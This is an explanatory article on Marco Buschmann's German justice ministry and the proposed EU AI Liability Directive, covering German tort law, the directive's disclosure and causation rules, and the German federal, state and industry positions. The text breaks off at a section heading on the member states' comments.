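# Marco Buschmann's justice ministry and the proposed EU AI Liability Directive

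## What the 2022 proposal would have changed in German law

The AI Liability Directive (AILD) was a proposed European Union law on compensation for people harmed by AI systems. The European Commission presented it on 28 September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their own laws, so Germany would have had to adjust its rules on torts and court procedure. The AILD dealt with how a person who may already have a claim under national law can prove it when the harm came about through a system that outsiders cannot inspect. It would not have created a new right to damages.

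The responsible German minister was Marco Buschmann, a lawyer from the pro-business, liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP). His official biography, the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Dr Marco Buschmann*, lists six years of practice at an international law firm and a doctorate on property protection in EU law. He held office from 8 December 2021 to 7 November 2024, according to the EveryPolitician database, and announced on his last day that he had asked the Chancellor to dismiss him (Buschmann, 2024). The AILD would have affected the Civil Code and the Code of Civil Procedure, which are both part of the justice ministry's remit, so the ministry was responsible for preparing the German position for the Council working party, where national officials negotiate a proposal before ministers decide.

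### The proposal's place among the EU's AI rules

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (AILD, 2022) has only nine articles, which make sense only alongside the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive (PLD). The AI Act sets safety and transparency duties for AI systems, which public authorities enforce, but it gives injured people no claim for damages. The PLD does, but only for defective products and mainly against their manufacturers, who are liable even if no one was careless. In 2022 the PLD in force dated from 1985. The Commission published a draft replacement on the same day as the AILD, and the replacement became law in 2024 with its own evidence rules. The AILD dealt with liability based on fault, meaning an intentional or negligent breach of duty. It would have covered claims against anyone at fault, including a business that had merely bought an AI system and used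 it badly. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), written by the parliament's research staff, makes the same distinction.

The AILD would have left national law to decide what counts as compensable damage, so the Commission's claim that it covered any type of damage and any type of victim was true only within those limits. German tort law, for instance, protects bodily integrity, property and personality rights but mostly refuses compensation for purely financial loss (Schoppmann 2024, *Die KI-Haftungsrichtlinie und das deutsche Recht*, a law student's comparison of the draft with German law). The proposal would not have changed that.

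The European Commission argued that the opacity, autonomy and complexity of AI can make it very hard, or very expensive, for victims to find the liable person and prove their case. It said courts might then adapt existing rules case by case, leaving companies unable to predict or insure their exposure. In a 2020 survey, 43% of firms that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. The Commission also expected member states to legislate separately if the EU did nothing, and pointed to national AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal, but not Germany.

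The impact assessment compared three options: easing the burden of proof; easing it and adding strict liability, meaning liability without fault, with compulsory insurance for certain risky uses of AI; or easing it now and reconsidering strict liability later. The Commission chose the third. In its public consultation, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions had strongly supported strict liability with insurance, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission estimated that its choice would add roughly €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the AI market in 2025. Much of that gain comes from avoiding a patchwork of new national laws, so it would be smaller if the member states would not have passed them.

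### Suing over AI harm under German law

Outside special regimes such as the one for road traffic, a German claimant starts from section 823 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*. In the English version, its first paragraph makes liable anyone who "intentionally or negligently, unlawfully injures" another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right. The second paragraph adds liability for breaching a statute intended to protect others. Schoppmann thinks that duties in the AI Act could count as protective statutes, but that the requirement of "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" may be too vague to qualify. The same duties could also help courts decide what care section 823(1) requires. German judges have long held that whoever controls a source of danger must take reasonable precautions to protect others, and they work out the details case by case.

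The claimant has to prove the breach, the injury, the resulting loss, and the causal links between them. When an AI system causes the injury by producing a wrong output, or by failing to produce one it should have, the claimant must also prove that someone's carelessness led to that output or failure. The explanation may lie in a neural network that even its developer does not fully understand.

The German Civil Code already helps some claimants by presuming fault, for example against employers for harm that their assistants do (section 831) and against those responsible for a building that collapses or sheds parts (section 836). Schoppmann concludes that courts should not treat an AI agent as an "assistant" under section 831, since section 823 already applies to the careless human behind the system.

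Manufacturers face a stricter, judge-made rule. The Federal Court of Justice established it in 1968 in the case of a chicken farmer whose birds had died after a vaccination. Once a claimant shows that a product left the manufacturer's control with a defect and that the defect caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, an overview by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists this reversal of the burden of proof as a standard feature of producer liability under section 823, but treats fault as the open question for users of AI. A company that operates somebody else's AI system is not a manufacturer, so the 1968 rule does not apply to it.

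German courts can also rely on prima facie evidence. If an accident is typical of a certain breach, the court may infer that the breach caused it, unless the defendant shows a serious possibility that it happened another way. It is uncertain how well this works for AI, because the inference depends on a typical course of events, and a court may not know what is typical for an opaque system.

Claimants can also struggle to obtain documents, because German procedure has no general duty to hand over files to an opponent. Under section 142 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge may order a party or an outsider to produce a document, but only if a party has referred to it. The order is at the judge's discretion, and judges refuse requests that merely search for a basis for a claim. Because the section requires a pending lawsuit, it is of little help to someone still deciding whether to sue.

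### Article 3: getting the evidence

Article 3 would have widened this route considerably, but only for high-risk AI systems, the category with the AI Act's strictest duties short of a ban. It was limited to these systems because the AI Act requires the companies behind them to keep technical documentation and logs, which could then be disclosed. The AI Act itself does not let injured people see any of these records.

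Two groups could have applied to a court. One was claimants who had already sued. They included heirs, insurers that had paid the victim and taken over the claim, and bodies acting for several victims. The other was potential claimants, who were still deciding. The second group had to clear two hurdles first:

1. They had to ask the company for the evidence and meet with a refusal. The company could be the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name; someone with the same duties as a provider; or the deployer, who uses the system under its own authority (the 2022 text still called it the "user").
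2. They had to give the court facts and evidence that made a claim for damages plausible.

A claimant who had already sued could also seek evidence from a provider or deployer that was not a defendant, but only after making every proportionate attempt to get it from the defendant. It was unclear what this required. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) asked whether some research would be enough, or whether the claimant would first have to exhaust section 142 or sue for information. The stricter reading could add months of litigation. Only claimants who had already sued could ask the court to have evidence preserved, and Taylor Wessing found no explanation for this restriction in the draft.

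The court would then have had to limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate. For example, the European Commission said a court could order disclosure of only the parts of a data set that a claimant needs to prove a breach of the AI Act. This prevents fishing expeditions, but the claimant has to pick out the relevant parts of records they have never seen, which Taylor Wessing rightly called a dilemma. The judge would also have had to weigh trade secrets and other confidential information, and could have restricted who read the documents or attended the hearings. Schoppmann notes that German patent courts already do something similar by letting a third person sworn to secrecy inspect the papers in the opponent's place.

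Some German commentators feared that companies would use front men to spy on competitors. Schoppmann answers that in Germany the loser pays the winner's legal costs, which should discourage sham claims. That argument is weaker for requests made before a lawsuit, when there may be no loser yet.

If a defendant disobeyed the court's disclosure order, the court would have had to presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care at issue in the missing evidence, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Refusing the injured person's earlier written request would not have triggered the presumption. It applied only to defendants in a claim for damages, so a company that ignored an order before the lawsuit risked nothing under this rule until the claimant sued and obtained another order. The draft contained no sanction for third parties who ignored an order. Taylor Wessing concluded that courts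 could not enforce disclosure by compulsion. However, in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the draft, the Commission assumed that national courts have means of enforcement and offered the presumption as a quicker alternative.

### Article 4: connecting the fault to the output

Article 4 was the more ambitious provision and the more intricate one; by 2024 a simplified version was under discussion. It would have required courts to presume the causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, on three conditions:

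- The defendant, or someone for whom the defendant is responsible, breached a duty of care that was directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The claimant could prove this, or the court could presume it from disobedience under Article 3.
- In the circumstances, it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant proved that the output, or its absence, gave rise to the damage.

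The court would have presumed only that the defendant's carelessness led to the AI system's output. It would not have presumed that the defendant was careless or that the output caused the injury. Schoppmann, following the law professor Gerhard Wagner, describes the effect as putting the injured person in the position they would have been in had a human acted in place of the AI system. The Commission also left out cases where the system only gives advice and a person then decides, since the claimant can trace the damage to that person's act.

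The European Commission illustrated the first two conditions with the example of a provider that fails to file documents with an authority. The provider has broken a rule, but the rule is not meant to prevent physical injury, and the missing documents are unlikely to have affected what the system did. Running a system outside its approved area, however, can meet both conditions if the accident happens outside that area.

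The draft specified which breaches counted for high-risk systems. A claimant suing a provider had to show at least one breach from a closed list based on AI Act duties: poor training data, insufficient transparency, a design that prevents effective human oversight, inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, or a failure to correct or recall a faulty system immediately. For a claim against a deployer, it was enough to prove that the deployer had not used or monitored the system according to the instructions, had not suspended its use when it should have, or had given it input data irrelevant to its purpose. The list for deployers was open, so breaches of other duties could also count.

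The presumption did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The Commission hoped this would reward companies for keeping good records and disclosing them. For all other AI systems, the presumption applied only if the court found it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove the link. The claimant did not have to explain how the system worked or why that made proof hard. People who used AI privately faced the presumption only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

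In every case the defendant could rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that the fault could not have caused the damage.

### What the Commission left out

The AILD contained no strict liability and no compulsory insurance. The European Commission reasoned that AI products that could threaten the life, health or property of the public at large, and so justify strict liability, were not yet widely on the market. It promised to review both questions five years after the deadline for national implementation. Member states would have had two years to implement the directive, so the review would have come about seven years after it entered into force.

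The AILD would also have harmonised national law only in part. Each country would have kept its own definitions of fault, causation and damage, and could have kept or introduced rules more favourable to claimants. Germany would therefore have kept its 1968 rule against manufacturers, which already relieves claimants of proving what went wrong inside the manufacturer's business. So the AILD would have mattered most in claims against deployers and in access to documents, where German case law had given claimants the least help.

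### A hypothetical lift accident

Suppose an office building's lift has an AI safety controller that uses sensor data to check whether the doorway is clear before the car moves. The controller is a high-risk system because it is a safety component of a product that must pass an outside safety assessment. Under its instructions, the building operator must recalibrate the door sensors every month and shut the lift down after a fault warning. The operator has done neither. A visitor steps in, the car starts with the doors still open, and she breaks her leg. She sues the operator, who is the system's deployer.

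Without the directive, the injured visitor relies on section 823. She can easily show that the moving lift car broke her leg, and the operator plainly owes visitors a safe lift. To prove that the operator ignored the instructions, however, she needs the maintenance records and the controller's fault log. If she knows enough to identify them, she can ask the judge for them under section 142, but the judge may refuse. Even if she gets them, the operator can argue that the controller's flawed model would have misjudged the doorway with perfectly calibrated sensors. She may persuade the court that neglected sensors typically cause accidents like this, in which case she can prove causation by prima facie evidence. If the court finds nothing typical about the behaviour of a learning system, she needs an expert to explain the controller's output, and she loses if the expert cannot do so.

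With the directive in force, she first writes to the operator asking for the records. When the operator refuses, she asks a court to order disclosure, still without suing. She presents her medical report and a witness who saw a fault warning on the display that morning, which should make a claim plausible. The judge orders the operator to disclose only the calibration records and the fault log for the weeks before the accident. If the operator still refuses, she sues and obtains a second order. If the operator disobeys that order too, the court presumes the breach.

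Under Article 4, ignoring the instructions is one of the listed breaches for deployers, and these instructions are meant to prevent injuries. It is reasonably likely that the neglected sensors influenced the controller's decision to move, and the claimant has proved that the movement broke her leg. The court therefore presumes that the neglect led to the wrong decision, and the gap in her expert's report no longer defeats her claim.

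The operator can avoid the presumption in two ways. It can show that the logs, together with expertise she could reasonably obtain, are enough for her to prove the causal link herself, in which case she must do so. Or it can show that the neglect made no difference, for instance because the sensor data correctly showed her in the doorway and the controller moved the car anyway. She would then do better to sue the controller's provider, against whom she would need to show a breach from the closed list, or its manufacturer under product liability law, which would not require her to prove fault. If she had tripped over the threshold before the car moved, Article 4 would not have helped her, because no output of the controller would have caused the fall.

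## The German response in 2022 and 2023

Germany set out its position on AI liability in 2020, before Buschmann became minister, in its answer to the Commission's white paper on AI, a discussion paper on possible legislation. The federal government was then a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, and Buschmann's FDP was in opposition.

### The position inherited from 2020

The German federal government agreed with the Commission that victims of accidents involving new digital technologies should have no less protection than victims of comparable accidents with older ones. It thought German law already provided this protection. It favoured selective changes to the PLD, above all to clarify that software is a product even without a physical object. It saw no current need to harmonise national liability law.

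The Commission had raised the idea of strict liability for operators of especially risky AI. The German government found the idea understandable, since German law already imposes strict liability for cars and drones. It would consider further strict liability only where an object was particularly dangerous, the manufacturer's liability was insufficient, and the people at risk typically had not chosen to be exposed. In its view, the danger depends on the kind of object, not on whether AI controls it. A special rule for AI could leave conventional and self-driving cars under different liability regimes for decades.

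The federal government's objections on the burden of proof matter more here, because the AILD deals almost entirely with proof. In German law, the burden of proof is tied to the particular claim. The government therefore expected inconsistencies if the EU harmonised the burden of proof but left the claims to the member states, which is close to what the Commission proposed two years later.

In its comments on product liability, the government also opposed making the burden of proof depend on how difficult or expensive the proof is. It argued that proof can be hard in other cases too and that courts can appoint experts, although it admitted that opaque systems would be difficult for them. The Commission nevertheless made the Article 4 presumption depend on difficulty of proof for AI systems outside the high-risk category. The government also wanted the rules left unchanged until practical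 problems had clearly emerged. That condition is hard to meet, because people who expect to lose for lack of proof often do not sue, so their claims never become cases to study.

Read literally, the 2020 paper implied that Germany would oppose the AILD. The best evidence of whether the new government still held that position comes from the parallel negotiations on the PLD.

### What the ministry and the minister said

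In December 2022 the Council circulated *German Non Paper Product Liability Directive* (2022), the German delegation's first comments on the opening chapters of the PLD draft. The delegation reserved its position on the whole proposal and warned that consultations within the government would continue for some time. It nevertheless supported "regulations to facilitate claimants' access to evidence" in principle, and extended that support to the burden of proof. This was a change from the previous government, which had thought the PLD's existing burden of proof generally adequate for AI.

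The delegation mainly criticized the evidence rules for relying on the courts. It would have preferred to give the injured person a right under substantive law to demand information directly from the company. Many member states have no procedure for obtaining evidence before trial, and the delegation thought such a right would be much easier for them to implement. It would also help claimants, who could look at the company's information before deciding whether to sue. The delegation wrote that having to go to court for this information might be a significant burden for individuals.

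The delegation also noted that a company could avoid the presumption of a defect by never keeping the required records, because it would then have no evidence "at its disposal" to withhold. The delegation wanted the court to presume a defect in that case too, and suggested counting documentation duties, such as those in the AI Act, among the safety requirements whose breach triggers the presumption. It also did not want manufacturers to escape liability by arguing that a defect lay solely in the source code, which the Commission had said was not a product.

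On these points the German delegation wanted rules more favourable to claimants than the Commission had proposed. Its only general statement about the balance of interests was a vague one, that the EU should ensure a high level of consumer protection while avoiding "unreasonable burdens for the economy". On the AILD itself, it said only that the differences and overlaps between the two directives needed clarifying, especially where both apply. The delegation preferred a direct right to information, which would also fit the AILD because even potential claimants needed a court order under Article 3, but it did not make that argument in this paper.

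The comments don't name a ministry, but justice ministry officials probably drafted them, since product liability is part of that ministry's remit. The comments are therefore reasonable evidence of the ministry's provisional position on the PLD, but weak evidence of Buschmann's own views, especially on the AILD.

In a written question on the AI Act, the Left party's parliamentary group asked who could be sued, and on what legal basis, if generative AI produced something that harmed a person's interests. The federal government replied in August 2023 that this depended on the right concerned (Bundesregierung 2023). It gave examples from existing data protection law, copyright law and the general right of personality, and did not mention the AILD in that answer. The economy ministry, rather than Buschmann's justice ministry, sent the reply on the government's behalf.

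Buschmann has no known public statement on the AILD from 2022 or 2023. He may have made one somewhere, but it does not appear in the places where one might expect it:

- In January 2023 he spoke about taking "controllable risks" in an interview by Grimm and Lange (2023), in *BUSCHMANN-Interview*. Out of context this could pass for a view on AI liability. He was talking about digitising public administration, and about officials who dare not try anything new for fear of making a mistake.
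- In July 2023 Sehl and Zimmermann (2023), in *BUSCHMANN-Interview*, asked him about his plans for a kind of ChatGPT for the justice system. He defended the use of language AI in the courts and criticised the habit of putting such projects off. Neither they nor Grimm and Lange asked him about compensation for harm caused by AI.
- In September 2023 he gave a keynote speech on digital law, printed as Buschmann (2023), in *Law and Freedom in the Digital Age*. He discussed surveillance, data retention and online platforms, but not AI liability.

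The keynote contains one distant parallel, a planned law against digital violence. Buschmann said it would allow a person injured by an online statement to ask a court to make the provider reveal the author. The court could first stop the provider from deleting the data, and would order disclosure only if it found the statement unlawful. He was therefore willing to let injured people obtain information from private companies under a judge's supervision. But revealing who wrote an insulting post is a much smaller disclosure than handing over the training data of a commercial AI system, and he did not connect the two.

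In September 2022, Buschmann gave a greeting at the opening of the Deutscher Juristentag, a large congress of German lawyers. Its civil law division debated whether the decisions of autonomous systems call for new rules on responsibility and liability. His greeting does not indicate which side he favoured.

None of this shows how Buschmann weighed innovation against the rights of people harmed by AI. His position can't be reliably inferred from the pro-business outlook of his party, the FDP. In the December 2022 comments, the German delegation asked Brussels for a broader right to information from companies, which would have been hard to predict from the party's programme.

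### The Bundesrat's opinion

The state governments were more forthcoming. On 16 December 2022 the Bundesrat (2022) adopted a detailed opinion on the AILD and sent it directly to the Commission. The federal government had to take the opinion into account in the negotiations but did not have to follow it, so the opinion cannot be taken as the ministry's view.

The Bundesrat's opinion was favourable, but its committees had disagreed beforehand about whether the Commission had gone far enough. In the *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2022), the environment committee asked for strict liability for AI systems operated in the EU. It argued that AI systems are only partly predictable, and that a provider may meet the AI Act's duties and still release a system that goes wrong. Making proof easier would then be of limited use, because there may be no fault to prove. The committee saw gaps particularly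 in compensation for financial loss, non-material harm, and damage to the product containing the AI, which the 1985 PLD did not cover. It also expected strict liability to make operators more likely to use only systems whose risks had been assessed in advance.

The legal committee and the committee on EU affairs wanted the Bundesrat to praise the Commission for creating no such liability. Only one of the two texts could be adopted, and the plenary chose the one praising the Commission. In its final opinion, the Bundesrat called it particularly positive that the Commission had addressed only the difficulties of proof and had interfered with national civil law no more than necessary.

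The plenary also dropped a proposal, backed by the EU and environment committees, to extend the disclosure rules in Article 3 to all AI systems. The rationale was that the technology itself makes proof difficult, whatever the system's risk category. That is hard to dispute, but without the record-keeping duties that apply to high-risk systems, a court might have had little to order a company to disclose.

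The Bundesrat supported both Article 3, on disclosure of evidence, and Article 4, on the burden of proof, which it thought could help put the parties on an equal footing in court. It noted that such disclosure was new to German procedure, and found that the Commission's graduated system for the burden of proof could fit into German liability law. The states were much less worried about incoherence than the federal government had been in 2020.

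The Bundesrat welcomed the draft's limits on disclosing trade secrets, but it wanted a further rule in the directive itself that only those involved in the lawsuit could see disclosed secrets. German civil hearings are generally open to the public, so a company might accept an injured person's lawyer reading its technical files but still object to a competitor hearing about them in court.

#### "Excessively difficult" and the high-risk problem

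The most probing criticism concerned the "excessively difficult" test for AI systems outside the high-risk category. The Bundesrat objected that the central condition of the presumption was a particularly vague term.

The Bundesrat first looked for guidance in the recitals, where the Commission mentioned the difficulty of tracing the influence of particular input data and of explaining how a system works internally. But these difficulties could affect a large share of all AI systems similarly, so they hardly help a judge tell one case from another. The Bundesrat then asked what level the difficulty was supposed to exceed, since there is no normal level of difficulty in proving something, even without AI, and it always depends on the case. It feared that courts would need years to settle the meaning, which would defeat the Commission's aim of clarifying the conditions for liability.

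It suggested comparing the claimant's difficulty with the difficulties that already justify easier proof under national law. German judges could then have applied a familiar standard by asking whether the victim of an AI system was as badly placed as the chicken farmer in the 1968 case. However, the rules would have been less uniform across the EU, because each member state has its own rules on easier proof and a claimant might qualify in one country but not in another.

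The Bundesrat also noted that the draft might treat some victims of high-risk systems worse than victims of ordinary ones, because the lists of qualifying breaches applied only to high-risk systems. Suppose a provider knowingly sells a system to a customer who is plainly unfit to run it, and a German court considers this a breach of the general duty of care. That breach could support the presumption if the system is ordinary, but if it is high-risk, the conduct must also breach a listed duty. The Bundesrat described both the provider and deployer lists as closed, but the deployer list was open, so the problem actually concerned claims against providers. It raised the point cautiously, asking only for a review of how the provisions fitted together.

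Other points from the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, concerned the AI Act. It thought the Act's definition of AI was so broad that it would cover any software using statistical methods, wanted fewer systems to qualify as high-risk, and warned against regulating AI-based medical devices twice. It also asked the EU to consider how rules could best support innovation, because it feared that overly strict or complex rules could keep small and medium-sized companies from using AI and leave Europe further behind China and the United States.

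#### The Commission's reply

The Commission answered the Bundesrat's resolution on 24 March 2023 in a letter signed by Vice-President Maroš Šefčovič and Justice Commissioner Didier Reynders, published as *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zu dem Beschluss des Bundesrates* (2023). The Commission explained that it had wanted to leave national courts appropriate room to interpret "excessively difficult", but conceded that the legislators could adjust the term during the negotiations to give everyone the necessary legal certainty.

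It conceded less on definitions. The AILD used the AI Act's terms so that a breach of the AI Act could help a claimant prove a case, and separate definitions would have created new uncertainty. For medical devices, the AI Act would deal with safety risks from AI, while the sector's own rules would cover the safety of the finished product.

The European Commission did not respond to the request for a rule keeping trade secrets from the public, or to the concern that high-risk systems might face narrower liability. The second omission is more surprising because the Bundesrat had pointed out a possible drafting flaw that nobody could have wanted.

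### The state justice ministers' request to Buschmann

In May 2023 the justice ministers of the German states made a request directly to Buschmann. Their conference, the Justizministerkonferenz, found in *Bericht der Länderarbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ zum Themenkomplex „Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz“* (2023) that the AILD offered a coherent answer to the difficulties people harmed by AI can face when claiming damages. The ministers welcomed that the directive would not create new forms of strict liability. They also wanted Germany to use the freedom the directive would leave it carefully, so that the disclosure duties and the protection of trade secrets would fit into German law.

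The states were more critical of the draft Product Liability Directive. They thought it went very far because it extended disclosure and easier proof to every product, whether or not it contained AI. They asked Buschmann, as federal justice minister, to press for their working group's demands in the European negotiations and to consider its findings again when Germany implemented the directives. The resolution does not show whether he agreed or what his officials then did in Brussels.

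The reasoning comes from *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023) by the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, a working group of the states led by North Rhine-Westphalia. Its subgroup on AI liability, led by Baden-Württemberg, drafted the report and discussed the AI Liability Directive with a Commission official in November 2022. The group's central claim was that the typical features of AI, such as opacity and the ability to learn, mainly make it harder to find out afterwards what caused a harm, rather than making harm more likely or more serious. If that is right, the law should make causes easier to prove and need not hold people liable who did nothing wrong.

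The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ preferred the AILD to the PLD draft for the same reason. The PLD draft would have made the new evidence rules available even to someone hurt by a collapsing ladder, who can usually have an expert examine it. The group thought such rules should apply only where a product's complexity or its use of AI makes causation hard to prove, and warned that the wider version could burden manufacturers and hold back innovation. The German delegation, by contrast, had not raised this objection in its December comments and had wanted to make disclosure easier to obtain.

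The group's claim about AI is plausible when a system fails because somebody trained or maintained it badly. It is less plausible in the case that worried the Bundesrat's environment committee, in which everyone takes proper care and the system still causes harm that nobody foresaw. Better access to the files would then show only that nobody was at fault. The revised PLD could help if the system was defective, but it would not make a business liable merely for operating the system.

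According to the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, the civil law division of the Juristentag voted in September 2022, a week before the Commission published its drafts, for strict liability for operators of some autonomous systems. It would cover systems whose operation endangers people and property to a degree comparable with cars or aircraft, and the details would vary by sector, degree of autonomy and risk. The federal government had also accepted strict liability for particularly dangerous things in its 2020 position. The Juristentag and the government disagreed on whether an autonomous system could count as particularly dangerous because of how it operates, or only because of what kind of object it is. The working group considered the vote but kept to its earlier rejection of strict liability.

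### Industry's first reaction

German business had a mixed response to the AILD. On the day the Commission published it, Bitkom (2022), the association of Germany's digital industry, welcomed the plan to settle the first basic questions of liability for harm involving AI. Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management, called AI an outstandingly important technology for the German economy and said that 65% of companies saw it as an opportunity for their own business, but only 9% used it.

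Most of the companies that the directive would have affected had not yet started using AI. Clear liability rules might have encouraged them to adopt it, especially as companies in the Commission's survey had named liability as a leading obstacle. But disclosure orders and presumptions might equally have given hesitant companies another reason to wait. Which effect would have been stronger depended on details still open in 2023, such as the meaning of "excessively difficult" and the protection of trade secrets.

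## The 2024 negotiations and the case for a separate AI liability law

### Why the talks resumed

The Council and the European Parliament had suspended work on the AILD while they negotiated the AI Act, according to MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*. The delay was reasonable because the draft depended closely on that law. By spring 2024 the texts of the AI Act and the revised PLD were settled, and the Council's working party on civil liability returned to the AILD on 17 May.

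France later recalled that most member states had expressed major reservations at that meeting about continuing the negotiations on the directive. Its account is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a compilation of national comments from October. The Parliament asked for a new impact assessment, and Linklaters, in *EU AI Liability Directive on hold*, expected the Parliament to recommend withdrawal if the result was unfavourable.

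On 24 July 2024 the European Commission's staff sent the member states three notes. One was an updated draft, the *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which aligned the terms and cross-references with the final AI Act and changed little else.

The European Commission's *Commission services considerations on possible substantive amendments* (2024) reviews duties that legislators added to the AI Act after 2022. Providers of high-risk systems must now investigate the causes of a risk as soon as they learn of it. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and some deployers must assess in advance how a system could affect fundamental rights. Makers of general-purpose AI models, which other companies build into their own products, also have new duties.

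The Commission asked whether each duty was directly intended to protect against the damage a claimant might suffer, as Article 4 required. It took no position, but its explanations supported different answers for different duties. It noted that a properly trained overseer with the authority to suspend a system could prevent harm, which is a reason to count a breach of the oversight duty. But it described the duties for general-purpose models as safeguarding societal interests "rather than addressing individual harm". On that reading, someone harmed by a badly trained model would have had to find another breach by its maker.

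### How the two directives compared

The third note, the European Commission's *Commission services analysis of the links* (2024), set the AILD beside the AI Act and the PLD, which became law that October as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The main differences between the two liability directives were these:

| | PLD | AILD as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Natural persons | Anyone with a claim under national tort law, including companies and public bodies |
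| Who can be liable | The manufacturer, or other businesses in the supply chain if no manufacturer is based in the EU | Anyone at fault, such as a provider, a deployer or a hacker |
| Damage | Death, injury, and loss of property or data outside purely professional use | Whatever national tort law compensates |
| Disclosure | From the defendant, once the claimant has sued | From providers and deployers of high-risk systems, even before a lawsuit |
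| What the court may presume | The defect, its causal link to the damage, or both | A breach of duty after disobedience to a disclosure order, and the link between the fault and the AI system's output |

Where the PLD applies, it helps the claimant more than the AILD would have. Under its Article 10, a court presumes a defect if the defendant disobeys a disclosure order, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. This test, which became law with the PLD, is much like one in the AILD that the Bundesrat had called particularly vague. Under the AILD, the claimant would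 still have had to prove in full that the output caused the damage.

The AILD would have covered claims that the PLD does not. The European Commission gave the example of a street-cleaning robot that hits a pushchair and injures the child. The parents can sue the robot's manufacturer under the PLD if the robot was defective. To sue the cleaning company that operates it, they need national tort law, and the AILD would have made their case easier to prove. If the same robot damages a car that belongs to a small company or the police, the owner cannot claim under the PLD, because only natural persons can.

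In another example, an AI system trained on incorrect data discriminates against a life insurance applicant and sets too high a premium. The applicant has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, so the PLD does not apply. The PLD also does not cover breaches of privacy or harm to a person's honour. With the AILD, the applicant could have sued the system's provider over the training data, or the insurer if it had entered wrong information about the applicant.

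This second group of claims was smaller than it appears from the examples. To recover a purely financial loss, a German applicant would usually have needed a claim from outside general tort law, such as one under anti-discrimination law. The Commission also cited discriminatory car insurance premiums, but the AI Act does not treat that use as high-risk, so the customer could not have obtained records under Article 3 and would have faced the "excessively difficult" test under Article 4. If an employee had set the premium after seeing the AI's suggestion, the AILD would not have helped the customer, because it did not cover decisions that people make on AI advice. Belgium objected that people review many consequential decisions in practice, and that the exclusion encouraged companies to have staff approve whatever the machine produced.

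### Arguments over a separate law

Claims against deployers were the best argument for the directive, because product liability law, however generous its evidence rules, does not cover a company that merely uses a system badly.

The Commission also argued that so many people help to develop and operate a high-risk system that a victim may not know whom to sue. Disclosure before the lawsuit was meant to solve this. In autumn 2024 Hungary, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, asked the member states whether a victim who sued several defendants before finding the right one could recover the costs. Finland answered that the victim could not, since it is reasonable to expect people to sue only the right defendant. Austria thought recovery very unlikely. These answers support the Commission's argument, because they show that a victim who sues the wrong defendant could be left with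 the legal costs.

France replied that the AI Act already requires companies to register high-risk systems in a public database with contact details. But among deployers, only public bodies have to register, and the database does not cover systems that are high-risk because they are safety components of products. The visitor injured by the lift in the earlier example would find neither the building operator nor the safety controller in the database.

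Some critics thought the Commission had done too little. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), called the two proposals "a half-hearted approach" in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), because liability would rest mainly on disclosure and narrowly defined presumptions. He considered the contrast between a fault-based AILD and a strict-liability PLD fictional, and wanted a single, fully harmonising regulation instead of two poorly coordinated directives.

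Hacker's alternative depends on whether a system should be able to operate without harming anyone. Self-driving cars and medical AI should, so he proposed strict liability for those responsible for such high-risk systems. A credit-scoring system, however, disadvantages the people it ranks low even when it works properly. Strict liability would make its provider pay for doing what society permits, so for systems like this he proposed only rebuttable presumptions of a defect or fault and of causation. This answers the objection that strict liability for AI would be indiscriminate, although courts and legislators would have to sort every high-risk use into one group or the other.

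The Parliament's new impact assessment, which its research service published in September 2024, reached similar conclusions, but Hacker wrote it too, so it is not independent confirmation. In *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024), Hacker criticised the Commission for examining too few options and for cutting short its cost-benefit analysis of strict liability. He recommended a mix of fault-based and strict liability, a scope that included general-purpose AI, and a regulation on liability for all software. According to Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, the study found that the AILD was still needed. But its recommendations would have required governments that doubted a modest directive to accept a much larger law. Denmark cited the idea of extending the AILD to software as a reason not to go beyond a rebuttable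 presumption.

The Freiburg think tank cep doubted that the EU had the power to pass the directive. The Commission relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows measures that improve the internal market. In *AI Liability*, Kullas and Harta (2024) argued that rules on disclosure and the burden of proof would not affect whether companies could sell AI products, and that harmonising them would not remove any noticeable distortion of competition. The PLD rests on the same article and contains similar evidence rules, so the objection cannot apply to all such rules. It is stronger against the AILD because member states could have gone further than the directive required, so companies would still have faced different rules in each country.

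Kullas and Harta also thought the disclosure duty violated equality of arms in court, since only the defendant had to produce evidence. The final PLD avoids this by letting a defendant request evidence from the claimant too. Kullas and Harta nevertheless considered the presumption of causality appropriate, given how complex and opaque AI systems are. Their criticism was therefore much narrower than that of several governments, which wanted to abandon the proposal.

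### The member states' comments

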